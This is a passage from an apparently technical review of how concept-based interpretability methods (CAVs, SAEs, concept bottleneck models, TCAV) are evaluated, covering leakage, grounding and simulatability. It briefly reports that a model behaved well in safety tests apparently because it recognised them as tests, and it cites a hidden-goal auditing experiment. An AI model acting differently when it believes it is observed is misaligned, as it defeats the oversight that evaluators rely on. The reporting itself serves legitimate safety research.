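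Attribution does not guarantee a repair either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three common problems with using a model's features to fix it. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once. The same change may work on some inputs and fail on others. Several features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause. In one case the paper cites, researchers used chat data to find a feature linked to a language model's refusals, but the finding did not generalise to ordinary web text.

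They also give an invented example in which a correct attribution is ambiguous. A model translates English into Spanish, where "doctor" needs a grammatical gender. In its training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron determines whether the translation is masculine. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is biased, but if it detects men, the model may simply be applying Spanish grammar. Both readings fit all the training data, so a developer who disables the neuron could remove a bias or break the grammar. To decide between them, the developer needs new examples, such as sentences about female doctors.

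Repairs based on features sometimes succeed. Lee and colleagues mention Sieve, a set of SAEs trained on code. Increasing the activations of its features related to regular expressions (patterns for searching text) improved a language model's performance on examples that needed such expressions.

Developers can also find a fault and have no way to remove it. Nicolson uses "debugging" to mean only the discovery of harmful biases, and leaves their removal to other techniques, such as editing the model or retraining it on different data. For example, heatmaps revealed that a pneumonia classifier was using the metal tokens that technicians place on patients during chest X-rays. Both the tokens and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals. Discovering this did not change the classifier, and covering the tokens might not be enough to fix it if the hospitals' images differ in other ways.

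Improving a model can also mean making it more interpretable, rather than repairing it. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) separates methods with this aim from those that help a model generalise to new data. Most of the work it reviews, including CBMs, aims at interpretability. Removing a shortcut falls under generalisation, where the survey lists two methods that build on CAVs, ClArC and Concept Distillation.

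### The families by tasks

The table below shows how each family of methods can support attribution, debugging and control. "Direct" means the method's own output is enough for the task. The other entries name the further step the task requires. Every entry means only that someone could use the method in this way, which is the weakest sense of support.

| Family | Attribution | Finding a fault | Repairing a fault | Control |
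|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVs and text vectors | Measure how the output responds to the vector | Suspect the concept first, then measure its effect | Retrain or edit the model | Add the vector to an activation and run f |
| Concept activation regions | Measure how the output responds near the region | Suspect the concept first, then measure its effect | Retrain or edit the model | Choose a direction into the region, then run f |
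| ACE and CRAFT | Score the importance of each group or direction | Inspect the images and recognise a shortcut | Retrain or edit the model | Turn the group or direction into a change in the activation, then run f |
| SAEs | Measure each feature's effect on the output | Name the features and recognise a shortcut | Edit features permanently, or retrain | Change a feature, decode it and run f |
| CBMs | Direct if f is a weighted sum | Direct if the shortcut is a named concept | Change f's weights, and retrain g if it also uses the shortcut | Direct: set the concept's value |
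| CBMs built from an existing network | Direct for the new model if f is a weighted sum | Direct for named concepts in the new model | Change f's weights; g stays the same | Direct for the new model only |

There is no column for helping clinicians because every row would have the same entry: test it with clinicians.

CBMs have the most direct entries, but those entries cover only the step from concepts to prediction. If "ruler" isn't on the concept list, a ruler in the input can still raise the value that g gives to "streaks", and the explanation will then attribute the prediction to streaks. When a CBM is built from an existing network, its direct entries don't apply to the original network, which may still be in use.

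"Direct" control means only that setting a concept's value changes the input to f. The final answer may stay the same or get worse.

### Simulatability as a stand-in task

Studies of real tasks are expensive, so researchers often measure simulatability instead, which is how well a participant can predict a model's output for new inputs after learning about the model from its explanations. This skill isn't useful in itself, because running the model is quicker. Researchers hope that people who can predict a model understand it, and will therefore notice its faults and know when to overrule it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a 2022 paper by Colin, Fel and colleagues, states this idea in its title.

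That paper and other early work tested human participants in controlled studies, which are costly and hard to scale. *ConSim* (2025), by Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, replaced the participants with large language models. It tested concept-based explanations of text classifiers, including one that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The language model, called the simulator, receives a description of the task and, depending on the test, explanations and examples of the classifier's predictions. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts. *ConSim*'s rankings of explanation methods were consistent across datasets, classifiers and simulators, which made the approach look promising.

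Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, reproduced the broad pattern, with SAEs ranked above the baseline without explanations and PCA near the bottom. But they found that the simulators could get high scores without using the explanations.

The classifier got half of the test texts right and half wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only the task description and the class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably the texts that mislead a classifier often mislead a language model in the same way.

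Adding explanations made little difference when class names were visible, even when the explanations were very different. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the SAE explanation for "dentist" was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified". The explanation from an older statistical method was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", listed as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 for both. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

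*ConSim* guarded against this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so the simulator has to work out what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested the safeguard with a deliberately useless explanation that only names the predicted class, so the concept for "surgeon" is "surgeon". This explanation provides no information about how the classifier works, but it outscored every other concept method because it reveals which profession each label stands for. A high score under this safeguard can therefore mean that an explanation reveals what the labels mean.

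These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so they were far weaker than today's best models. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, but it might also get better at solving the task without them, so it isn't obvious how the result would change. Explanations lowered the scores of one of the four simulators, unlike the others. They helped most on a dataset of emotions with labels as similar as "anger" and "annoyance", where guessing from the text alone is hard. Poché and colleagues recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks, extra examples of the classifier's mistakes, and the useless explanation as a baseline.

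Human participants can probably use a similar shortcut. A person who sees a photograph of a zebra can guess that a good classifier will answer "zebra", whatever the explanation contains.

### People who can change the concepts

Another way to test people's understanding is to have them act on it. Koh and colleagues reported that CBMs become more accurate when a program replaces wrong concept values with the true ones. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) instead let people change the values themselves, using a slider for each concept, and watch the model's answer update.

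Their larger study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, play 15 games of blackjack each. A CBM suggested moves in every game but the first. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. One version of the model was very accurate, and another had learned from cards in a different style. Some participants saw only the suggested move, while others also saw the concepts or could adjust them. Other groups had sliders and heatmaps. The table shows how often players chose the best move according to a standard strategy guide.

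| | With the accurate model | With the inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, on its test images | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| Players who saw only the suggestion | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Players who also saw the concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Players who had sliders but did not use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Players who had sliders and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts improved players' accuracy (p = 0.042), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the concepts had no effect. This evidence is fairly weak because the researchers ran about ten such tests. The sliders produced no significant improvement, and only 23 of the 52 players who had them used them. Those 23 chose to use the sliders, so they may already have differed from the rest.

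In the other study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They had help from a CBM that was right on 70% of the images. Seven participants made 93 changes to concept values, 14 of which changed the model's answer. Those seven were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the others. Everyone had access to the concepts and sliders, so the study can't show whether doctors would have done as well without them.

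In both studies, people's changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but they improved the accuracy of the model's final answers only with the inaccurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues infer that the models weighed concepts differently from people. A valid correction can also leave the decision unchanged, as in the melanoma classifier with three concepts. If a dermatologist sees no blue veil and changes its value from 0.2 to 0, the logit falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the classifier still favours melanoma.

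The blackjack study also shows why agreement with a model is a poor substitute for performance. Agreement was 86.7% when players used the sliders and 77.1% when they did not, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Researchers who measured only agreement might have concluded that the sliders worked.

### Usefulness or understanding

Nicolson argues that measuring how well an interpretability method explains a model is difficult and perhaps impossible, and that researchers should instead measure whether the method is useful for a particular purpose and a particular kind of user, such as an engineer, a clinician or a patient.

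A Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda came to a similar view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team regrets measuring progress by how well SAEs reconstructed activations with few features. Lower error seemed better, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more by testing SAEs on specific tasks. It had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. SAEs were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a language model can recall facts about a particular person or thing. The team concluded that SAEs are powerful tools for discovery, but that anyone who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

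The team's main example is Anthropic's safety test of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, apparently because it often recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. A method's tick for control ought to rest on comparisons of this kind.

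Judging methods by tasks has a risk known as Goodhart's law. When people optimise a measure, it tends to stop measuring what they care about. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss a careful liar. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's approach, describes this as a risk to the whole framework. The useless explanation that scored best on the simulatability test is a clear example.

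*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025 and written in a personal capacity, defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. It argues that a fix nobody understands can stop working without warning, like a software bug fixed by toggling settings until it went away, and that understanding is more likely to carry over to future models that work differently. One test of such understanding is to write an explanation of when each feature activates, replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. Every current method scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind.

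A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to choosing goals in advance, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. On the other side, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. A commenter on the ambitious proposal adds that to be certain of even one answer about a model, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in it.

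Usefulness seems the better standard for someone who has to choose a method for checking a melanoma classifier, because the user and the task are known and the choice can't wait until the network is completely understood. But judging methods by a fixed list of tasks can undervalue those that reveal unexpected concepts. A test that names the concept in advance doesn't measure whether a method can reveal a surprise like the basketball jerseys.

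One solution is to plant a fault and keep it secret from the testers. Google DeepMind cites an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. Similarly, one team could train a skin classifier to rely on an artefact, and a second team could try to identify the artefact, with some members using concepts and others using only heatmaps or the training images.

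## Whether a named concept is what its name says

Anyone who uses a model's concepts for attribution, debugging, control or finding a planted artefact has to trust the concepts' names. Each task assumes that the detector labelled "streaks" detects streaks, but it can fail to do so in several ways.

- Poor grounding means that the detector responds to something other than the part of the input that shows the concept, such as the colour of the surrounding skin.
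- Leakage means that the detector's value contains information about the answer beyond what the concept means.
- Low purity means that several detectors match the same concept about equally well, so no single one stands for it.
- Entanglement means that two concepts share a direction or a detector, so one cannot change without the other.

A concept detector can be highly accurate without detecting the concept it is named after. If nearly all the melanomas in a collection have streaks, a "streaks" detector that actually recognises melanomas, by whatever features, will usually be right about streaks.

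### Measuring leakage

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure leakage with a score that Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025, concept-to-label leakage (CTL). For concept i it is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(cᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ*; y)/H(y)).

y is the correct answer, cᵢ is the value the model gives the concept, and cᵢ* is the concept's true label. H(y) is the entropy of the answer, which measures in bits how uncertain someone is about it before seeing anything. I(c; y) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing c reduces that uncertainty. A model's score is the average over its concepts.

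Suppose that half the photographs in an invented collection show melanomas, so that H(y) is 1 bit, and that streaks appear in 80% of the melanomas and 20% of the harmless moles. The true label for streaks then provides 0.28 bits about the diagnosis. Suppose also that g gives "streaks" these values:

| | Melanoma | Harmless mole |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks present | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Streaks absent | 0.2 | 0.1 |

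The concept accuracy is 100% because these values always classify streaks correctly when rounded to 0 or 1. The diagnosis can always be determined from the unrounded values, so they carry the full 1 bit of information about it. The CTL is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, and rounding would reduce it to 0.

A CTL of 0 doesn't prove that a detector is sound. If the "streaks" detector responds only to rulers, and rulers predict melanoma exactly as well as streaks do, the two terms cancel. Detecting this error requires a test of grounding.

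### Accurate concepts with weak grounding

CBM-Bench covers six CBMs trained on concept labels and five that discover their concepts. The six all use the same image network, ResNet-50, and the results average three training runs. Three of the six models pass on soft values: the standard CBM, the concept embedding model, and the minimal CBM (MCBM), which adds a training penalty against leakage. The other three pass on hard values. One is an autoregressive CBM, which uses its earlier concept predictions to make the next one, and two are versions of a stochastic CBM, which models how concepts vary together.

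Alshami and colleagues used CUB, the photographs of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used, and two collections of photographs with labelled parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. They measured grounding as the share of a concept's heatmap that falls inside the region annotators marked for it, from 0 to 1. They repeated the measurement with three kinds of heatmap: Grad-CAM; Guided Grad-CAM, which adds pixel-level detail; and Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by the derivative of the concept's value with respect to that pixel.

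| | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes and concepts | 200 and 112 | 158 and 40 | 20 and 89 |
| Concept accuracy, without the MCBM | 95–96% | 98–99% | 96–97% |
| Task accuracy, hard CBMs | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |
| Task accuracy, soft CBMs | 70–74% | 71–75% | 80–83% |
| Task accuracy, ordinary network | 73% | 77% | 89% |
| Grounding, Grad-CAM | 0.26–0.40 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.06–0.07 |
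| Grounding, Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53–0.68 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Grounding, Input×Gradient | 0.22–0.29 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.05–0.06 |

The concept accuracies are less impressive than they look. A typical PartImageNet photograph shows about three of the 40 parts, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 92% of the time. Only the MCBM has low accuracies, 72% on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part, though it reaches 98% on PartImageNet. Its designers measured about 96% on birds with a different selection of attributes, so the benchmark's settings may partly explain the low scores.

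Grounding is weak, but the raw scores need to be compared with a baseline. A part covers about 7% of the image on average in PartImageNet and about 5% in Pascal-Part, according to the sizes Alshami and colleagues list, so a heatmap spread evenly over the whole image would score about 0.07 and 0.05. Against that baseline, the PartImageNet detectors show a little grounding and the Pascal-Part detectors almost none. The sizes listed for CUB are those of whole birds, so its higher scores may partly reflect heat that fell somewhere on the bird.

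The kind of heatmap also affects which model looks best. On CUB, the MCBM ranks last with Grad-CAM and joint first with Input×Gradient. The correlation between these two heatmaps' rankings of the six models is −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). All three kinds of heatmap show poor grounding on small parts, but they don't reliably show which CBM has the best grounding.

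The benchmark's SUB test, which Bader and colleagues published in 2025, needs no heatmap. It uses generated bird images in which one attribute has replaced another. The six CBMs detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of the images, and correctly stopped reporting the old one in 50% to 61%. The models probably recognise the species and then output its usual attributes, so a "black wings" detector would actually detect species that usually have black wings. CUB's labels encourage this because they are the same for every bird of a species.

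The remaining measures concern how concepts relate to each other and to the prediction. To measure purity, Alshami and colleagues score how well each detector matches each true concept. They add the uncertainty that remains about the concept given the detector's output to the uncertainty that remains about the output given the concept, then convert the total t into an agreement score, 1/(1 + t). Purity is the average gap between a concept's highest and second-highest scores. Hard CBMs had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets. But purity also depends on the data. If black wings and black backs nearly always occur together, even perfect detectors for them will each match both concepts well, so their purity will be low.

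A test called output completeness removes concepts in order of influence and tracks how fast task accuracy falls. Accuracy fell quickly for most of the models, so a few concepts held most of the evidence. The concept embedding model was the least affected on every dataset, so its evidence is spread across more concepts, and a short list of its top concepts omits more of that evidence.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

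We can roughly estimate how much leakage contributes from the PartImageNet results. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true part labels, entered as ones and zeros, and it named the right class about 12% of the time. Accuracy was this low because the part names fall into 11 groups, such as "Quadruped Head" and "Quadruped Tail" or "Bird Wing" and "Bird Foot", and do not distinguish one four-legged animal from another. If the 158 classes were equally common, a classifier given only the group could be right about 7% of the time (11/158). The labels also indicate which parts are in view, which raises accuracy a little.

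Hard CBMs reached 9% to 10% accuracy, about the most the true labels allow, while soft CBMs reached 71% to 75%. The last layer of a soft CBM receives only the concept values, so at least 59 percentage points of its accuracy must come from information in those values that the true labels lack. Hard CBMs made about as many mistakes about the parts without becoming more accurate, so such mistakes can't explain the difference.

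That leaves the exact size of each value. If "Quadruped Head" is 0.97 for one breed of dog and 0.99 for another, both round to 1, but the last layer can use the difference. The user would see the same explanation for both dogs: a head, a body, feet and a tail. The concept embedding model can hold more of these differences because it has 16 numbers per concept, but the standard CBM reached 71% with one number each. The MCBM reached 72%, so its penalty was evidently too weak in this comparison to remove them.

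The CTL scores were higher on PartImageNet than on CUB, as this would suggest. But CTL measures one concept at a time, so it can understate the combined leakage from 40 slightly leaky values.

### Whether leakage is a fault

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez linked leakage to incomplete concept lists. When the concepts do not determine the answer, g can reduce the model's error by putting the missing information into the concept values. They proposed passing on hard values instead, and the autoregressive CBM in CBM-Bench is their design. The hard models showed almost no leakage in the benchmark, so the remedy works, but it lowers accuracy when the list is incomplete.

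Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the problem to the training objective, which rewards each value for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. A value could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

One way to test whether a concept is what its name says is to leave some properties off the concept list and train a separate network to recover them from the concept values. In one experiment, the task was to name the shape of a single object in computer-generated pictures of a coloured room. Beyond what the true concepts revealed, the concept values of a standard concept bottleneck model removed 18% of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and walls, and 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

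The MCBM penalises any difference between a concept's value and a target that depends only on the true label, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". In the invented example, this would push the 0.9 and 0.8 for streaks towards the same number. With a strong penalty, the leakage in the coloured rooms fell to zero, and accuracy at naming the shape fell from 100% to 30%. Almudévar and colleagues don't count the drop in accuracy as a loss, because it shows that the predictions rely less on unlisted properties. The penalty was much less effective on real photographs. For birds, the hidden information fell only from 3.8% to 2.4%, while task accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%.

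Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, thinks that trying to remove leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He proposes to aim for "benign leakage" instead. Each concept's representation should have a part that changes when someone corrects the concept, and a residual part that does not. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

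- The residuals R contain whatever the image X reveals about the answer Y beyond the concepts C, or I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- The information that a concept itself provides about the answer is in the part that changes.

To encourage this, he added a training penalty for wrong answers when every concept has its true value. He then trained a leaky CBM on birds, with only 22 named concepts and 500 extra unnamed values, and compared it with a CBM that had no extra values and very little leakage. The leaky model was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the other. They predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model responded well to corrections. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' last layers. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as for two non-leaky models trained from different starting points (4.5). Without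 the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

The result on corrections is important because the usual complaint is that leakage ruins them. The overlap in weights is weaker evidence. 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones on named concepts, and the extra 26 points of accuracy must have come largely from the unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a non-leaky model cannot fully explain its predictions either when the list is incomplete, but that seems wrong. If f uses only the named concepts and each value represents the concept it is named for, those values fully explain the model's output, however inaccurate it is, though they can't explain the correct answer.

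He also sets aside the worry that leakage helps models learn shortcuts, arguing that all deep networks can learn them. But if a melanoma classifier used rulers in the images as a shortcut, someone checking it would have trouble detecting this in the unnamed values.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding a separate unnamed value for useful information that the concepts miss, which would resemble Espinosa Zarlenga's 500 extra values. This is a sensible compromise because a reader can see how much of a prediction comes from a component marked "unnamed", but not how much comes from the same information when it is hidden inside "streaks".

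CBM-Bench includes a summary score that assumes leakage is harmful:

intervention risk = CTL + (1 − grounding) + (1 − purity).

All three terms lie between 0 and 1 and have equal weight. This assumes that a tenth of a point of leakage does as much damage as a tenth of a point of poor grounding, and the benchmark doesn't test this by correcting concepts. The grounding term also depends on the heatmap method. On CUB, switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM lowers the risk by 0.37 for the same standard CBM and by 0.27 for the same concept embedding model. The hard CBMs, which are wrong nine times out of ten on PartImageNet, get a lower risk there than the soft ones. Alshami and colleagues call the score a heuristic and separately report its parts, which are more informative.

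### Concepts learned from examples

The CBMs in these comparisons had concept labels for their training images. A post-hoc CBM instead uses a CAV for each concept, trained on a small set of examples, so its concepts have been checked less. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, rebuilt the post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues for CUB and checked whether the concepts it ranked as important were present in the image.

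The top-ranked concept was present in only 49% of the test images, and in 55% of the images the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top-ranked concept was "white throat". For a brown pelican, the top five concepts included a bill shorter than the head.

The detectors are somewhat better than this suggests. Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value times weight, the usual measure of a concept's contribution. When they ranked by value alone, the top concept was present 84% of the time. A concept's absence may also be legitimate evidence in some cases, because values in a post-hoc CBM can be negative, and a negative value times a negative weight gives a positive contribution. The lack of a white throat can therefore count in favour of a redstart, but a display that shows only "white throat" would still mislead the reader.

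The locations were worse. Aysel and colleagues made a heatmap for each concept and checked whether its hottest area contained the centre of the right body part. For the top concept, the hottest twelfth of the image contained it 13% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance. The hottest half contained it 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one example, the heatmap for "blue crown" highlighted an area near the bird's leg.

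Nicolson examines three properties of CAVs that can make explanations misleading, using a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes as well as real photographs.

CAVs can be entangled. Nicolson built three versions of the synthetic dataset with an increasingly strong association between "red" and "triangle", and compared the CAVs for the two concepts by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near 0 means the directions are unrelated, and one near 1 means they are almost the same. When two directions overlap, a test of how sensitive the network is to triangles partly measures its sensitivity to red. The signs of melanoma could have the same problem if they tend to occur together.

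CAVs also depend on the layer. Nicolson found that CAVs for the same concept in two different layers affect the network differently. This happens because the network replaces negative sums with zero. Adding 1 to a neuron at 2 raises the next layer's input by 1, but adding 1 to a neuron at −2 changes nothing, because the result is still negative. The same step therefore has different effects for different images, and no single vector in the next layer can match all of them. "Streaks" at one layer and "streaks" at another are strictly different concepts, and their importance scores can conflict.

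Finally, a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in its training images. A CAV trained on images with stripes on the left differs from one trained on images with stripes on the right. Nicolson recommends training CAVs at several layers, checking whether related concepts overlap as expected, and mapping where in the image each CAV is sensitive. These checks take little effort, and an audit of a melanoma classifier is hard to trust without them.

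### Features from sparse autoencoders

A feature from an SAE has no name until somebody gives it one, and it may respond to several unrelated things. Alshami and colleagues compared two measures of such mixed meaning on the five CBMs that discover their concepts. Both measures use the highlighted regions of the 15 images that activate a concept most. In the older measure, a vision-language model describes each region in a few words, and more varied descriptions give a higher score. Their own measure instead converts each region into a list of numbers with DINOv2, an image network, and counts a concept as mixed if the regions form clearly separate clusters.

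Two of the five CBMs use Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse features to fine ones. These two were among the most mixed by the description measure but the least mixed by the cluster measure. When 45 people judged 60 concepts, their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the cluster measure and 0.18 with the description measure. The cluster measure looks better, but it isn't good enough to settle whether any one feature has a single meaning. By this measure, a third of the best model's features were mixed when tested on everyday scenes, though the threshold was low enough to count even weakly separated clusters.

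A third measure scores how distinct the directions in an SAE's dictionary are from each other. All three SAE-based models scored close to 1, but random directions in a 768-dimensional space would score about 0.99.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE features with human labels for birds and everyday scenes. For each labelled attribute, they searched for up to three features that together were active on the images with the attribute and inactive on the rest. Then they edited photographs to change one attribute, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the features matched to "spotted" switched on and those matched to "plain" switched off.

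Trained SAEs did much better on both tests than untrained ones, whose features hardly responded to the edits. A measure should at least score trained SAEs above untrained ones, but three existing measures did not do so consistently. One barely distinguished trained SAEs from random numbers, another did not distinguish the two on the birds, and the third gave untrained SAEs a higher score than trained ones.

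Klotz and colleagues also found that bigger dictionaries can be worse. In one common type of SAE trained on birds, the match with human labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A large dictionary has more features that fit the labels by coincidence.

Every SAE matched the labels far less well than a linear probe, the kind of classifier that produces a CAV. The probe had the advantage of learning from the labels, which the SAE used only to select features, but anyone who has the labels can train a probe. Evidence from language models is similar. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a study of probes built on SAE features, among the work showing that SAEs generalise poorly.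 The team at Google DeepMind also found SAEs disappointing on unfamiliar data.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the true features. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

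They then trained SAEs on a small language model and handicapped some of them. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine of at least 0.8. The handicapped SAEs did nearly as well as the normal ones on the usual tests. In one test, a language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the handicapped SAEs and 90% for the normal ones. Single features detected concepts such as a text's topic with 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for the normal SAEs, and scores for editing facts were about equal.

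This is a serious problem for the tests, but it doesn't show that SAE features are random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a very different direction, so the SAE can still learn a lot. Stricter handicaps did more damage, and with the directions completely fixed, the SAE explained 58% of the variation instead of 85%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, which is fair. Running the image edits of Klotz and colleagues on the handicapped SAEs would be useful, since that test is much harder to pass by accident.

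A feature with a good name can still fail to activate when it should. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features stayed active. They used GPT-2, a small, old language model, and SAEs that keep only the k largest feature values. Common features nearly always stayed active, but rare ones did so 65% of the time when k was 32 and 50% when k was 128, even though the larger k gave better reconstructions. Most of the features that dropped out had barely made the top k, where a slight change in wording can push them out. Adding a training objective that keeps such features ranked above competing ones raised the rate for rare features by about nine percentage points. These experiments used text, but a feature for a sign that appears in few skin photographs would also be rare, and a slight change in lighting might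 have the same effect as a paraphrase.

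## Attribution and its faithfulness

Even if the "streaks" detector in a melanoma classifier does detect streaks, an auditor still needs to know how much the predictions depend on it. Researchers call this a concept's importance, but they use the word for several quantities, and a concept can rank high on one and low on another.

### Four meanings of importance

The invented classifier with three concepts computes

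logit = 2.0 × streaks + 1.5 × blue veil + 1.0 × ruler − 2.

For the photograph in that example, the three values were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, which gave a logit of 0.9.

Sensitivity is how much the output would change if a concept's value changed slightly. In this classifier it equals the concept's weight, so streaks rank first (2.0), then the blue veil (1.5), then the ruler (1.0).

Contribution is how much a concept added to one prediction. Multiplying each value by its weight gives 1.8 for streaks, 0.3 for the veil and 0.8 for the ruler, so the ruler ranks above the veil. An auditor who saw only the sensitivities would rank the ruler last, although this shortcut supplied over a quarter of the evidence for melanoma in this photograph. Contributions also depend on a baseline. The ruler's contribution is 0.8 relative to a photograph whose ruler value is 0. If the average photograph in the collection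 has a ruler value of 0.7, the ruler contributes only 0.1 more than usual.

A list of concepts is complete if together they are enough to reproduce the output. If an explanation left out the ruler, the other two concepts and the bias would give a logit of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The list would be incomplete even though both its entries were accurate.

A concept's causal effect is how much the output changes when the concept changes in the world, for example when a clinician photographs the same mole without the ruler. The new image goes through g, so every concept value can change. Suppose the ruler's value falls to 0 and the value for streaks falls from 0.9 to 0.7, because the ruler's tick marks had looked a little like streaks. The logit then falls by 1.2, from 0.9 to −0.3, although the ruler's contribution was only 0.8. Winkler and colleagues measured this kind of causal effect when they added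 scale bars to photographs of moles.

A hospital that wants to know how the classifier would behave in a clinic without rulers needs the causal effect of rulers on the classifier's output. Most attribution methods measure sensitivity or contribution instead, because these can be computed without new photographs.

### Counting signs with TCAV

The best-known method, testing with CAVs (TCAV), measures sensitivity. Kim and colleagues first train a CAV, v, from example images. For an image with activation a, the sensitivity of class k's logit to the concept is

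S(a) = ∇fₖ(a) · v,

where ∇fₖ(a) lists the derivatives of that logit with respect to each neuron. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(a) is positive:

TCAV = (images of class k with S(a) > 0) / (all images of class k).

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives the usual interpretation of the scores, in which a score near 1 means the concept pushes predictions towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

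Kim and colleagues use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores stay consistent across training runs. If n runs have an average score T and a standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = (T − 0.5) / (s/√n).

A concept passes if a value of t at least as far from zero as the one observed would be unlikely when the true average is 0.5. The threshold for p is half the usual one, to correct for testing more than one hypothesis. A concept can pass without mattering much. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average score of 0.52 gives t = 4.5, which is highly significant, even though the concept raises the logit for barely more than half of the images.

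Counting signs also ignores the size of each effect. Suppose a small step towards "streaks" raises the melanoma logit at a rate of 0.01 for 90 melanomas and lowers it at a rate of 5 for 10 others. The TCAV score is 0.9, although the average sensitivity is −0.49.

In the last layer before the output, the score contains even less information. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, proved that it can only be 0 or 1 when the rest of the network is a weighted sum plus a bias. The proof is short. If fₖ(a) = w·a + b, its derivatives are the weights w whatever the image, so

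S(a) = w · v

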